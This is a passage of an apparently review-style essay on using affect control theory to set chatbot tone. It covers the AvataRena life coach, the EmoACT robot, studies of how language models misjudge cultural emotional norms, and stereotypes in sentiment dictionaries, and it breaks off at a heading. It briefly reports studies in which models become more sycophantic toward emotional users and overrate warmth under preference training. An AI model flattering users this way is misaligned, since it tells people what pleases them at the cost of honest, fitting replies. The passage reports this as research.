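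In the final test, judges scored complete systems for emotional appropriateness, from 0 (bad) to 2 (good). The judges knew which relationship each system assumed.

| System | Simpler network | More varied network |
|---|---|---|
| Without the theory | 0.41 | not tested |
| Speakers are friends | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Speakers are enemies | 0.49 | 0.59 |

Only the score of 0.59, achieved when the program acted as an enemy, was significantly better than the score of the system without the theory. Few developers want a chatbot to play that role, and the score was still well below 1, which meant "satisfactory". With friends, the theory's targets were sometimes extravagant. For "I have no fear of failure", the acts closest to the target were "thank" and "propose marriage to".

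Language models have since replaced the clumsy sentences with fluent ones, but it is still unclear what it means for a reply to match a target emotional profile. Asghar and colleagues observe that even a person would find it hard to answer "I failed my exam" with exactly the right amounts of evaluation, potency and activity, and that many different sentences could match the same profile.

### A life coach built on ChatGPT

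Lithoxoidou and colleagues built AvataRena, an animated life coach that replaces the weak sentence generator with ChatGPT. It also uses DeepMoji, but keeps only the most probable emoji instead of averaging all 64. Five volunteers rated the emojis for evaluation, potency and activity, and their ratings agreed closely. Interact finds the act in the 2015 US dictionary that best matches the emoji's ratings, treats it as the user's act and calculates the best response.

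The system then turns the target into an instruction for ChatGPT. It divides each dimension into three equal ranges, with boundaries at -1.43 and 1.43, and labels them. Evaluation can be negative, neutral or positive; potency can be "dis-empowering", "apathetic" or "empowering"; and activity can be "passive", "indifferent" or "energetic". Combining the labels gives 27 possible tones. ChatGPT receives the three labels with the user's message and must answer in at most 300 characters, ending with a relevant question.

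These labels discard most of what the equations calculate. Applying them to acts from earlier examples gives the following instructions.

| Target act | Profile | Instructed tone |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's usual act toward a boss | (1.84, 0.03, 0.74) | positive, apathetic, indifferent |
| Employee's act after correcting the boss | (1.96, -0.37, 0.86) | positive, apathetic, indifferent |
| Tutor's "counsel" | (2.0, 1.5, -0.5) | positive, empowering, indifferent |
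| Coach's "cheer" | (3.61, 3.25, 3.34) | positive, empowering, energetic |

The employee's two acts differ because the correction changed the relationship, but ChatGPT would get the same instruction for both. The middle labels also have the wrong meaning. An act of medium potency is neither strong nor weak, but an apathetic reply suggests that the speaker doesn't care, and a calm counsellor should not sound indifferent to someone whose boss has just humiliated them.

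The paper gives no identities for the coach and the user, although the equations need both. Without them, readers can't repeat the calculation or tell whether the coach was cast as a counsellor, a friend or something else, the choice that should matter most according to the theory.

#### The emoji ratings and the theory's scale

The volunteers rated emojis from 0 to 5, but the theory's scale runs from -4.3 to 4.3. The paper describes no conversion between the scales, and its example, a broken-heart emoji with the profile (0.43, 1.33, 0.72), suggests that there was none. If these are the original ratings, the usual conversion is to subtract the midpoint of 2.5 and multiply by 1.72.

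| Broken heart | Evaluation | Potency | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 0.43 | 1.33 | 0.72 |
| Converted to the theory's scale | -3.56 | -2.01 | -3.06 |

The converted profile is very bad, weak and quiet, as one would expect of a broken heart. The printed profile, read on the theory's scale, is nearly neutral, somewhat powerful and slightly lively. That would explain the odd match with "grasp", which led to the target of "cheer".

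If the researchers used unconverted ratings throughout, no message could have a negative profile, however desperate the user was. An emoji with middling ratings of 2.5 on every dimension would count as good, powerful and lively, close to the profile of "praise" (2.96, 2.5, 1.5) in the survey for the BayesACT tutor. The system would have calculated its replies as if nearly every user had approached the coach in good spirits.

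#### What the 1,480 questions measured

To test the coach, Lithoxoidou and colleagues used 1,480 questions and answers from Counsel Chat, a public collection in which therapists answer mental health questions. ChatGPT replied to each question once with the tone instruction and once without it. DeepMoji assigned an emoji to each reply, and the researchers measured how far the emoji's profile was from the theory's target. The mean distance was 14.76 with the instruction and 24.07 without it, and the difference was both large and statistically very clear.

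The researchers call this distance "deflection", but it is between one reply and one target and doesn't cover a whole event, so it is not comparable with the 2.0 for "employee corrects boss".

The printed formula also cannot have produced these averages, one of which is 24.07. It gives the ordinary straight-line distance, which is at most about 14.9 between opposite corners of the theory's scale. Even between an emoji rated from 0 to 5 and a target on the theory's scale, the distance could not exceed about 16.1. The researchers must have used squared distances, as the theory does elsewhere. If so, the guided replies missed their targets by an average of about 2.2 points on each dimension, compared with 2.8 for the others. This is a real improvement, but the remaining error is more than twice the one-point limit that Shank and colleagues used for an accurate prediction.

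Individual scores seem to depend heavily on which emoji DeepMoji picks. One person wrote that a boyfriend of three weeks needed time to think about the relationship. Both versions of ChatGPT advised giving him space and supporting him. The guided reply scored 2.56 and the other 26.2. The scores probably differed so much because a few words of sympathy changed the most likely emoji.

In another example, a user asked what to do about a parent and a therapist who were drugging a child to stop the other parent's visits. The reply written without the theory said to report this to the authorities immediately and mentioned child welfare services. The reply guided by the theory called it a difficult situation and suggested legal advice. The guided reply scored better (1.9 against 5.44, where lower is better), but the unguided reply was more direct about protecting a child who might be in danger.

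The researchers also used Interact to classify the replies. "Applaud" and "cheer" made up 84 percent of the results without the theory and 30 percent with it, which they interpret as a move away from constant positive feedback. It is unclear whether these words describe the coach's reply or the response Interact would expect to it. Neither reading fits the paper's examples of unguided replies well, since in those the coach recommends therapy, openness or a report to the authorities and does not cheer anyone. If the ratings were not converted, the scale alone could lead Interact to classify ordinary replies as applause.

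The experiment counted closeness to its own target as success. It also gave ChatGPT no instruction about tone in the version without the theory, so it can't separate the effect of the theory from the effect of asking for any particular tone. A better comparison would have ChatGPT write some replies with a sensible fixed instruction, such as "warm and calm", and others with a tone chosen at random.

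It would also need people to judge the replies. Lithoxoidou and colleagues plan a trial with users and a comparison with the therapists' answers, which are already in the data. The test involved only one culture's norms, since the dictionary was American and most of the therapists worked on the US west coast.

### Whether a language model keeps the tone it is given

A system like AvataRena relies on its language model to follow instructions about tone. Fazzi, Heinrich and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Get Too Excited*, tested this with 12 language models that anyone can download. They told each model to play a person in a certain mood, described by how pleasant and how energetic it was, and a separate program rated the replies. Pleasantness and energy are close to the theory's evaluation and activity. The researchers left out the counterpart of potency because it is often hard to detect in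 text. That difficulty is a problem for affect control theory, which separates an obedient reply from a guiding one mainly by potency.

The models controlled pleasantness better than energy. When they also had example sentences to imitate, the best correlation between the requested and measured tone was 0.84 for pleasantness and 0.59 for energy. For the weakest models, requested and measured tone were almost unrelated. Replies were generally more pleasant and less energetic than requested. When a model was asked to express a negative mood, its replies were often more than two steps too pleasant on a five-step scale. A chatbot with this tendency would have difficulty sounding indignant on behalf of a humiliated user, even if the equations specified that tone.

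Fazzi and colleagues then had pairs of copies of the same model talk for 20 rounds, one in a very pleasant mood and the other in a very unpleasant one. With Llama 3, a model from Meta, the difference in pleasantness shrank from 2.0 steps to 0.2. With Mistral, it shrank only from 1.9 to 1.4. Most of the models lost their assigned tone under their partner's influence. The results are weak evidence about current systems, because the models were small and today's chatbots have far surpassed them, and no humans took part in the conversations. Developers still have reason to check tone over a whole conversation and not just in the first reply.

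More recent evidence also suggests that the user's emotions affect a model's tone. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared replies to posts with and without emotional context. In 42 of 49 combinations of model and emotion, emotional context significantly increased the model's use of intensifying language. In 46, the emotions in the reply also diverged significantly from the user's, particularly when the user's were negative. Divergence can be appropriate, since a comforting reply to a frightened person should not sound frightened. But the same tone instruction may produce a stronger reply for an upset user than for a calm one, so a system would have to measure the reply and correct it.

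Developers can also adjust the model itself instead of its instructions. *From Rational Answers to Emotional Resonance* (2025) describes "emotion vectors", which strengthen or weaken a model's emotional expression depending on the size and direction of the adjustment. A similar adjustment for each EPA dimension would avoid crude labels such as "apathetic", but developers would still need a reliable way to measure the EPA profile of a whole reply. A language model could replace DeepMoji here, but the ratings that Ogg and colleagues tested covered single words and pictures, not whole replies, and left out potency.

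### A robot in Sweden and Italy

Corrao, Nardelli and colleagues (2025), in *EmoACT*, used the theory to decide which emotion a robot should show. The robot, a humanoid called Pepper, told a story and let the listener choose how it continued. The program used the listener's face, gaze, distance and choices to estimate how the listener currently saw the robot. It compared this impression with the robot's fixed identity to calculate an emotion. The robot then showed anger, fear, happiness, sadness or a neutral state through its body movements and eye colour.

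The program used simpler rules than the theory's emotion equations. For example, it calculated pleasantness mainly as the goodness of the impression minus the goodness of the identity, plus one. An event that perfectly confirmed the robot's identity would therefore produce the same mildly pleasant feeling whatever that identity was, whereas in the theory the feeling is more pleasant when the identity is better.

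The printed profile for anger, (1.95, 1.34, 1.78), is also strange, because it describes something good, powerful and lively and points in almost the same direction as the profile for happiness. A minus sign may be missing from the paper. If it was also missing from the program, the robot could easily have shown anger when the calculation called for happiness. People in a preliminary survey also often mistook the robot's angry body movements for happy ones. The researchers blame Pepper's rigid plastic face, which can seem to smile.

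Fourteen people at Örebro University in Sweden and 16 at the University of Genoa in Italy took part. Each person met the robot twice, once with emotional displays and once without. In Sweden the robot displayed an emotion only after the listener had made a choice, while in Italy it did so with every new sentence. Because the groups were small, the researchers used a significance level of 0.1 instead of the usual 0.05.

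Listeners in both places rated the emotional robot higher for agency, which covers abilities such as planning and recognising emotions. In Italy they also rated it higher for seeming to feel emotions itself. In Sweden the robot without emotions scored slightly higher on this on average, and several people found the emotional one frenetic and unnatural. Neither group found the emotional robot significantly more likeable, intelligent, humanlike or safe.

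These ratings show that people can notice a robot's emotional displays if there are enough of them. But because the comparison robot displayed no emotions, the ratings can't establish whether the theory chose the right ones. A robot that picked its emotions at random, as the control version of the BayesACT tutor did, might have seemed just as capable of feeling.

The study took place in Sweden and Italy, but it was not a cross-cultural test. The robot behaved differently in each country, the Swedish group included several nationalities, and the two groups rated even the robot without emotions differently. The researchers therefore did not directly compare the ratings of the two emotional robots. They also did not give the robot separate Swedish and Italian norms.

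None of the systems described here has been tested by giving users from two cultures replies based on both cultures' norms. This gap matters because the ability to change dictionaries is a main argument for using the theory in chatbots. A test could follow the plan of Smith-Lovin and Douglass's study of two congregations. For example, German and Moroccan users could each rate replies calculated from both dictionaries, without knowing which was which, alongside replies from a language model that didn't use the theory. If each group did not prefer the replies based on its own dictionary, the cultural data would be adding nothing that users could notice.

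## What language models already do with emotional norms

A chatbot without a sentiment dictionary still answers the humiliated user in some tone. Its language model has already learned some emotional norms from many accounts of bosses, employees and friends. Affect control theory is worth adding only if it corrects the model's mistakes or lets developers see something they otherwise couldn't.

A language model's own knowledge of norms may be good enough for a single society. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) cites earlier work in which language models estimated everyday American norms more accurately than most human participants did. A developer with only American users might reasonably see no need for a separate set of equations. The case for the theory is stronger if models misidentify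 who did what to whom, or if they estimate one culture's norms much more accurately than another's.

### Who did what to whom

Ala Tak, Anahita Bolourani, Daniel Shank and Jonathan Gratch tested the first possibility in *Impact of LLM Alignment on Impression Formation in Social Interactions*, presented at the 2025 Conference on Language Modeling. They created nearly 26,000 synthetic events that varied in how pleasant, powerful and lively their elements were, then compared the impressions that language models formed with the theory's predictions. They tested several versions of Llama 3, which different developers had adjusted in different ways, and used GPT-4 as a baseline.

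The models' impressions depended overwhelmingly on who the actor was, and little on what the actor did or to whom. In the theory's equation for how good an actor seems, the act counts almost as much as the actor's identity. Leaving aside the smaller terms, the same boss should seem about 2.7 points better after helping someone than after abusing them. A model that relies almost entirely on the word "boss" would miss most of that difference.

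Preference training, which is meant to improve a model's replies, did not reliably help. Tak (2025), in *How Language Models Form Social Impressions (and what that reveals)*, reports that it made some models more extreme in their preferences and moved others further from affect control theory's predictions. Developers therefore can't assume that a model people like talking to will also judge social events as people do.

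Tak concludes that most models form impressions very differently from humans, but the study compared the models with the theory's predictions rather than with new human ratings. The result applies to human judgement only as far as those predictions are accurate. The predictions have less evidence behind them for weak or quiet acts, and a systematic set of synthetic events probably includes many such acts, so some of the disagreement could come from errors in the equations. The main finding is harder to dismiss, because studies in several languages agree that people judge actors by how good their acts are. A model that ignored the act would therefore differ from people as well as from the equations.

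The study also concentrated on impressions of gender, so the models may do better at judging how kind or powerful someone seems. Rating isolated events is an unusual task for a chatbot. In conversation, an ordinary chatbot responds differently to "my boss praised me" and "my boss humiliated me", so it must take the act into account there, even if the models ignored it when rating events. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, and current ones are much better.

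### Emotions that connect people and emotions that set them apart

Cristina Salvador and colleagues' original survey of emotional expression in the United States, Mexico and Chile, *Emotionally expressive interdependence in Latin America* (2024), provides a comparison with real people. The researchers distinguished socially engaging emotions, which connect people to one another, from disengaging ones, which assert the individual. Closeness, friendly feelings, guilt and shame are engaging, while pride, self-esteem, anger and frustration are disengaging. Guilt counts as engaging because it pushes people to repair a relationship.

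The 598 participants imagined doing well or badly in an exam, or hearing good or bad news about friends and family, and rated from 1 to 6 how strongly they would express each emotion. Latin Americans said they would express engaging emotions more than disengaging ones, and European Americans said the reverse. Latin Americans were also more expressive overall. The University of Michigan's summary of the research, *Emotional expression is about fostering connections, not asserting individuality* (2023), presents this as a challenge to the idea that people who show their feelings are displaying their individuality.

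A second survey added Colombia and Japan. The Japanese participants expressed positive emotions less than the other groups did, but guilt and shame more. Japan and Latin America are both considered places where people see themselves as closely tied to others, so a single tone for all "collectivist" users would be wrong for at least one of them.

Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Expressing Social Emotions*, gave the first survey to six language models: DeepSeek R1, OpenAI's o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Phi 4, Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 32B. They told each model to answer as a white American, a Mexican or a Chilean, and ran every question 190 times, which produced 164,160 answers. (One table in the paper swaps the labels for anger and guilt, but its definitions and results follow the grouping above.)

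Every model rated engaging emotions higher than disengaging ones for both Latin Americans and European Americans. This matched the pattern for Latin Americans but reversed the one for European Americans, even though most models' training text probably describes Americans in more detail than anyone else. The researchers also checked several finer patterns, adding a point for each finding a model reproduced and subtracting one for each it reversed. No model scored more than 4 on a list of eight findings.

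The reversal came largely from very high ratings for closeness and friendliness. Most models correctly rated anger and frustration above guilt and shame, so they may not misjudge an American's anger at a boss as badly as the reversal suggests. The models overrate warmth, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that this may come from preference training, which rewards models for being pleasant to the user. If so, the ratings for Americans may partly reflect the models' own trained friendliness.

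The models' answers also varied much less than people's. The researchers measured this with the effective number of points on the scale:

N = e^(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of answers at point i. N is 1 if every answer is the same and 6 if the answers are spread evenly over all six points. For the American persona, N averaged 2.79 for the models and 4.94 for people. For the Mexican and Chilean personas, it averaged 3.3 and 3.23 for the models, and 5.26 for people in both countries. The models also resembled one another more than they resembled people, with an average correlation of 0.72 between models and 0.47 between models and people.

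Some of this narrowness comes from the design. The survey reached about 200 different people in each country, whereas the models received the same short description each time. A fairer test would vary age, work and family background along with nationality. Adding randomness to the answers made Qwen's ratings much more varied, but they matched the survey less well than before.

The Mexican and Chilean personas first received Spanish prompts, as the human participants had. When the researchers switched to English, every model's score improved by one to four points. They infer that the models can draw on their knowledge of Latin Americans more easily in English. Another possibility is that the models use the rating scale differently in Spanish, which would distort a comparison between Spanish answers for Mexico and English answers for the United States. Either way, a developer can't assume that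 a chatbot will follow Mexican norms better when it replies in Spanish.

The models' answers also depended on how the question was asked. In the original test, only Mistral and Qwen correctly portrayed Latin Americans as more expressive overall. When the researchers instead asked which of two people would express an emotion more strongly, the other four models chose the Latin American more often, while Mistral and Qwen chose the American. The reversed American pattern persisted in every model except Gemini. Asking in only one way is therefore an unreliable test of what a model has learned.

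These questions are also about what a person would express, not how a chatbot should reply. Bhattacharyya and colleagues warn against using their results as a template for how AI should treat people from these countries. A chatbot that overestimates how much warmth Americans would express won't necessarily be too warm toward them, although the two errors could easily occur together.

### Reading an emotion across cultures

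A chatbot has to work out what the user feels before it chooses a tone. In *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution*, Turdubaeva and Lee (2026) separate the culture of the person who describes an emotion from the culture of whoever interprets it. They used 5,250 accounts of emotional events that students in 15 countries wrote for a 1990s survey. They asked six models (GPT-4o, Gemini, Claude, Mistral, Qwen2 and DeepSeek) to identify the emotion in each account, answering in turn as a person from each of the 15 countries.

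The writer's country made more difference than the interpreter's. Most models were right between 70 and 76 percent of the time, whichever nationality they adopted. But GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 62 percent for writers from the hardest countries, China and Zambia, and Mistral's fell as low as 46 percent. Giving the interpreter the same nationality as the writer only sometimes helped. GPT-4o was somewhat more accurate on Chinese accounts when it adopted a Chinese nationality, but Mistral was slightly more accurate on them when it adopted a Brazilian one.

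The interpreter's nationality mattered so little partly because of the scoring, which counted an answer as correct if it matched what the writer had felt. If Indians would see shame in a Swiss account of anger, a model that imitated them faithfully would lose a point. The test measures whether a persona helps a model understand the writer, not whether the persona is realistic. The accounts were also translated into English, which may have removed clues that a Chinese reader would have noticed in the original.

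The models had most trouble with emotions that the humiliated user might well feel. They recognised joy almost perfectly, but they confused shame with guilt and anger with disgust, and they often labelled shame, anger and disgust as sadness. A model that mistakes anger for sadness may offer sympathy when the user wants support for their anger. Affect control theory could help with some of these errors, since anger usually seems more powerful than sadness. It would help less with shame and guilt, which probably have similar EPA profiles.

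People may also express distress without naming an emotion. Clinical studies have found that depressed patients in several Asian populations report more physical symptoms, such as fatigue and pain, than Western patients. In one study, 60 percent of Malaysian Chinese patients first reported physical symptoms, compared with 13 percent of white Australians. In *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?*, Sakai, An and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models reproduce this difference. They described a depressed person from one of six countries and asked the models to choose one, three or five symptoms from a list of 14.

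The researchers tested GPT-4o and small versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek R1. With English prompts, only 3 of 30 combinations of model and question matched the clinical pattern. Each model selected certain symptoms for almost everyone, such as fatigue for Llama, GPT-4o and Qwen, and low mood for DeepSeek. Explicitly telling the models to consider the person's cultural background made little overall difference.

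Switching to Japanese, Chinese or Hindi improved the match in 15 of the 30 combinations, which is no better than chance. The improvement was statistically clear only for DeepSeek, and GPT-4o's match got worse throughout. These results concern depression rather than everyday upsets, but they suggest a practical risk. If a user in Japan reports headaches and poor sleep since a meeting with their boss, a chatbot that treats this purely as a medical question may miss that the user feels humiliated.

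### Tests of newer models

Many of these models were small or are now old, so later tests are a better guide to what chatbots can do. *Culturally-Aware Conversations* (Havaldar, Rai and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing the tone of a reply. The researchers used OpenAI's o3 to generate 48 short conversations between people such as a boss and an employee, two friends or a married couple. Each conversation had five possible replies with the same content but different styles, ranging for example from proud to humble. The researchers checked all 240 replies and lightly edited about 30. Three people from each of eight countries chose the most suitable reply, and five models then tried to choose as people in each country would.

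The models, which included GPT-5-mini and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, were right on average 64 percent of the time for the United States, 52 percent for Japan and 49 percent for India. These figures are less impressive than they look because the researchers accepted a range of answers. In one example, three of the five replies count as correct, so a model choosing at random would have a 60 percent chance of being right. The range is narrower when the raters agree, so those conversations are harder to get right by guessing.

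Accepting a range is a sensible alternative to the single average in a sentiment dictionary, but it doesn't fully account for divided opinion. The researchers centred the range on the mean and made it wide enough to cover the middle half of a normal distribution. If the three raters choose replies 1, 3 and 5, the accepted range runs from 2 to 4, and two of the raters' own choices would count as wrong. More raters would make the range more reliable, but a range around the mean would still describe a split population badly.

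The newest and largest test, by Eriksson and colleagues, used GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. More than 25,000 people in 90 societies had rated how appropriate 15 everyday behaviours, such as talking, flirting or reading a newspaper, would be in 10 situations. The researchers named a society and asked each model to estimate that society's average rating.

All four models made societies look too similar, with estimates that varied between societies less than half as much as the real ratings did. They also had trouble identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. For a typical scenario, their estimates correlated with the survey at only 0.23 to 0.33, which accounts for about 5 to 11 percent of the variation. The models did better on kissing and flirting, perhaps because people write more openly about cultural differences in what counts as vulgar.

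When the researchers named no society, the models' answers were much like those they gave for the United States. Yet these answers were not especially close to Americans' survey answers. A chatbot without cultural instructions may therefore follow a simplified picture of American norms.

Prompts in local languages brought modest improvements here, whereas English prompts worked better for Mexico and Chile. But none of the four models recovered the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where participants had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, whether prompted in English or Arabic. For the user who grew up in Rabat, writing in Arabic might steer a chatbot toward some general idea of Arab norms but give it little information about Morocco.

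The survey is an imperfect standard because its samples were not nationally representative, and on average 70 percent of participants were students. The high share of students is unlikely to explain the poor results, because students' averages were almost identical to those of the full samples, and asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its accuracy. The behaviours in the survey are also more public and ordinary than comforting someone. Models may be more accurate about comforting than about reading a newspaper in company, but the studies of emotion give little reason to expect this.

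Even these models now have successors, including GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5, which may do better. But the 2026 tests found the same basic weakness in models from several companies, so a developer should check a new model before assuming the problem is gone.

### Three ways to supply the missing norms

The simplest remedy is an instruction in the prompt, such as "reply as a close friend in Morocco would". The tests above mostly used such instructions, and naming a culture changed the models' answers, though often too little or in the wrong direction. Developers can also give the model outside information or calculate a target with affect control theory.

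*Affective-CARA* (Pussadeniya, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2025) describes a system that takes the second approach. It uses a knowledge graph, a collection of linked statements about, for example, how a particular group expresses an emotion. Each emotion in the graph has values for valence, arousal and dominance, which correspond closely to evaluation, activity and potency. The system looks up entries relevant to the user's culture, generates a reply and checks it against those entries and the expected emotion. If the reply fits either too poorly, the system tries again. During training, the language model is also rewarded for fitting the entries, for emotional consistency and for good feedback from users.

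This resembles the response selector that Campos-Castillo and colleagues proposed, but the norms come from a different source. The graph started from StereoKG, a collection of 4,722 stereotypes about five religious groups and five nationalities. The researchers say the system needs these stereotypes to recognise and reduce bias, and describe a process for finding stereotypes and balancing the graph. But the model is also rewarded for following norms from the same graph, so any stereotype that remains after this process could become a standard for good replies.

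The reported 61 percent reduction in bias doesn't show that the stereotypes have gone, because the measure is based only on how close the cultures come to appearing equally often. A graph with the same number of insulting statements about every group would get a perfect score. The score for cultural richness, 9.32 out of 10, is also doubtful. The printed formula counts cultural concepts in the graph, not in the replies, and isn't capped at 10. It also can't account for the paper's score of 6.41 for Qwen2.5-Omni, a general language model used as a baseline.

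More relevantly, the system recognised emotions about equally well in five broad regions. Its scores ranged from 0.79 out of 1 for South Asia to 0.85 for Western countries, while Qwen2.5-Omni's ranged from 0.52 to 0.78. The system's replies also got higher ratings for emotional appropriateness, but the paper doesn't describe the raters. In a separate "simulated interactive evaluation", 87 percent of its outputs were judged culturally appropriate and emotionally resonant. Tests with real users from the cultures concerned would provide much stronger evidence.

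*ArtECulture* (2026), a benchmark of emotional responses to artworks, gives some independent support for giving models cultural knowledge explicitly. A cultural knowledge base improved every model's predictions without further training, though training on examples improved them much more. On another benchmark, however, the outside knowledge biased one model's predictions. How people respond to paintings also may not predict how they want a friend to respond to bad news.

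The three approaches have different strengths.

| Approach | Accuracy | Inspectability | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Captures some broad patterns but makes cultures too similar | Anyone can read the instruction, but not how the model applies it | Any culture, role or situation, without a warning when the model is guessing |
| Affective-CARA's knowledge graph | Good reported scores, but weak measures and a starting point in stereotypes | Developers can read the entries, but not trace all their effects on the trained model | Ten groups at the start, with failures for cultures that are missing |
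| Affect control theory | Measured sentiments, but old data and uncertain equations outside English | Developers can check every step up to the target profile | About ten countries, with roughly 1,000 to 2,400 concepts in most general dictionaries |

The theory has one clear advantage in accuracy over an instruction. A sentiment dictionary records the answers people gave in two places, so it doesn't shrink the difference between them as a language model's guess does. This helps only if the difference affects the chatbot's reply. The life coach AvataRena, for example, reduced the theory's targets to three rough labels, which would erase many cultural differences as effectively as the language model does.

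The theory is also the easiest to inspect, since its equations and survey details are public. With an instruction, the developer can only find out what the word "Moroccan" changed by comparing replies. All three approaches become equally hard to inspect at the last step, when a language model turns the guidance into sentences.

An instruction can cover far more than the theory. It can include the facts that the user grew up in Rabat, works in Germany, prefers short answers and has just been attacked for the third time this month, most of which the theory has no place for. But a model given an instruction also produces a confident reply for a country it has learned very little about, whereas a missing dictionary at least makes the gap obvious.

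A developer could combine the approaches by putting survey results into the prompt. For a Japanese student, the prompt could include Japanese raters' scores for how powerful students and professors are, and the model would apply them to the conversation. The model would still interpret the user's story but would no longer have to infer the sentiments. It is unclear whether it would use the scores well, and *ArtECulture* is a reason to test this on the same kind of conversation that the chatbot will have.

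People from the relevant cultures would have to judge the results. *SPLIT* (2026), a benchmark of emotional-support replies in English and Ukrainian, compared automated judges with human ones. Their scores had a weak positive correlation for empathy (0.198) and a negative one for cultural grounding, so a developer who relied on an automated judge for cultural grounding might have picked the replies that people rated lower.

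The theory may also be useful for checking a language model without controlling its replies. Tak argues that developers need such frameworks to see when models depart from human social understanding. For example, a developer could ask a model how powerful a student seems in Japan and in the United States, and compare its answers with the two dictionaries. If the model gives nearly the same number for both, the developer has found a specific gap before any user encounters it. If the model's number differs from a thirty-year-old survey, the developer would need new ratings to find out which is wrong.

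## How stereotypes enter the predicted reply

A sentiment dictionary records its raters' prejudices along with their other feelings. If many raters look down on a group, its label gets a low score, and the equations use that score in every event involving a member of the group. Stereotypes can also enter when a system decides which label fits the user, or when it applies one average to everyone in a country. Developers can reduce each of these effects, but every remedy means losing something that made the theory attractive.

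### When help counts as a surprise

Sociologists have used low ratings of this kind to study prejudice. In *Stigma Sentiments and Self-Meanings* (2006), Kroska and Harkness used the EPA profile of "a mentally ill person" to measure how a culture regards people with a mental illness. They were exploring a theory that a diagnosis makes this low opinion personally relevant to patients and damages their self-image. Their follow-up, *Coping with the Stigma of Mental Illness* (2011), used Interact to develop hypotheses about why patients hide their treatment, try to educate others or withdraw. Kroska and Harkness treated the low ratings as evidence of a social problem, whereas a chatbot would use them to help choose its reply.

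Readers can calculate the effect from published numbers. The University of Waterloo's *Equations and Concepts Averaged Across Sexes* combines the Indiana ratings with a version of the 1978 American equations that averages the coefficients for women and men. The table below shows the deflection, calculated from these ratings and equations, when an "assistant" answers, aids or admonishes different people.

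| Recipient | Goodness of recipient | Answer | Aid | Admonish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 1.52 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Doctor | 2.23 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| "Schizophrenic" | -1.31 | 2.7 | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| Unemployed person | -1.49 | 3.4 | 8.2 | 3.5 |
| Victim | -1.97 | 4.4 | 9.9 | 3.8 |

Help disturbs expectations less than a reprimand does for the employee and the doctor, but more for the other three. If the boss fires the humiliated user, so that "employee" becomes "unemployed person", the deflection of the same help rises from 1.9 to 8.2. With a threshold of 5, the response selector that Campos-Castillo and colleagues propose would let the assistant reprimand all five people but stop it from helping the three who probably need help most.

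Most of the difference comes from how good the help seems. "Aid" starts with a goodness of 2.65. It ends at 2.47 if the recipient is a doctor but at 0.88 if the recipient is a "schizophrenic", and that drop alone adds 3.1 to the deflection. The balance term causes much of the drop because the raters see the recipient as bad. The assistant's goodness rises from 1.64 to 2.55 after helping the doctor but falls to 1.03 after helping the person with the psychiatric label. The help also raises that person's goodness from -1.31 to -0.46, which adds further to the deflection.

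Giving the chatbot a more caring role does not solve the problem. If a "nurse" replaces the assistant, aiding a victim scores 11.2 and admonishing one scores 5.9.

A real chatbot would probably not reprimand a victim, because its language model would seldom generate such a reply. The selector would more likely choose the cooler of several kind replies. "Aid" is also an unusually strong act. "Advise" scores 1.3 for a doctor and 4.0 for a "schizophrenic", so a threshold of 5 would allow it for both. If the equations are solved without restricting the act, the assistant's best act has a goodness of 1.67 toward the doctor and 0.75 toward the "schizophrenic", so two users who ask the same question could get replies that differ in warmth by almost one point.

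Theory also gives reason to doubt that people find such help surprising. Kroska, Powell and colleagues (2023), in *Affect Control Theories*, summarise experiments by Chelsea Kelly on what makes an event seem likely. An event seemed normal only if it had low deflection and its participants and act belonged to the same social institution, such as medicine. When an event fitted the institution but had high deflection, people tended to reinterpret it until it made sense. Most people would presumably understand that a nurse who helps a patient with a psychiatric diagnosis is doing an ordinary job, but a selector that checks only deflection would not take this into account.

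The effect also depends on which culture's equations the system uses. Kroska and colleagues report Jun Zhao's comparison of American equations with Chinese ones based on 1999 data from Shanghai. Someone who is kind to a devalued person is stigmatised in the American equations but can gain a better image in the Chinese ones. A low entry might therefore distort replies more in an American system than in a Chinese one.

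### Gender, sexuality and race in the same list

In the Indiana ratings, "woman" is nearly a point better than "man" but more than a point less powerful. Solving the equations for the best act toward a boss gives (1.68, 0.78, 0.61) for a woman and (1.18, 0.88, 1.06) for a man, so the woman's act is half a point nicer and almost half a point calmer. The difference is too small for the theory to predict reliably, but if a chatbot based its advice on it, it would tell women slightly more often than men to be pleasant to a boss who had humiliated them.

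Other words carry stronger stereotypes. "Bachelor" has the profile (1.09, 1.11, 1.87) and "old maid" has (0.61, -1.17, -1.69), so the raters saw the unmarried man as strong and lively and the unmarried woman as weak and quiet. A system that searches the dictionary for the nearest profile could label a user an "old maid" by accident, though few systems would choose that label deliberately.

Simulations by Shane Soboroff and Christopher Kelley, also in the collection that Kroska and colleagues introduce, predict that a woman who shows her competence causes less deflection if people see her as working for the group than if they see her as selfish. A chatbot that minimised deflection under such norms might therefore advise a woman to present her achievements as a service to the team. The advice could work, but following it would take effort that a man might not need to make.

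The ratings for sexual orientation show how a dictionary can preserve old attitudes. "Heterosexual" has a goodness rating of 1.62, "homosexual" 0.51, "gay" 0.26 and "lesbian" 0.15. Students gave these ratings between 2002 and 2004, before any American state except Massachusetts allowed same-sex couples to marry, and a new survey would probably give different results. The label only slightly changes the deflection for aiding someone, from 2.1 for "heterosexual" to 2.6 for "gay".

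Race is harder to assess. The goodness scores are 1.61 for "Afro-American", 1.37 for "Hispanic-American", 1.18 for "Native-American" and 1.05 for "Asian-American", but the list has no corresponding label for white Americans. "Asian-American" is also close to neutral in power and activity, while "Afro-American" is noticeably livelier, which resembles familiar stereotypes. The favourable scores are weak evidence that the raters had no prejudice, because students may avoid giving a racial group a low rating even on an anonymous survey.

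### Editing the dictionary

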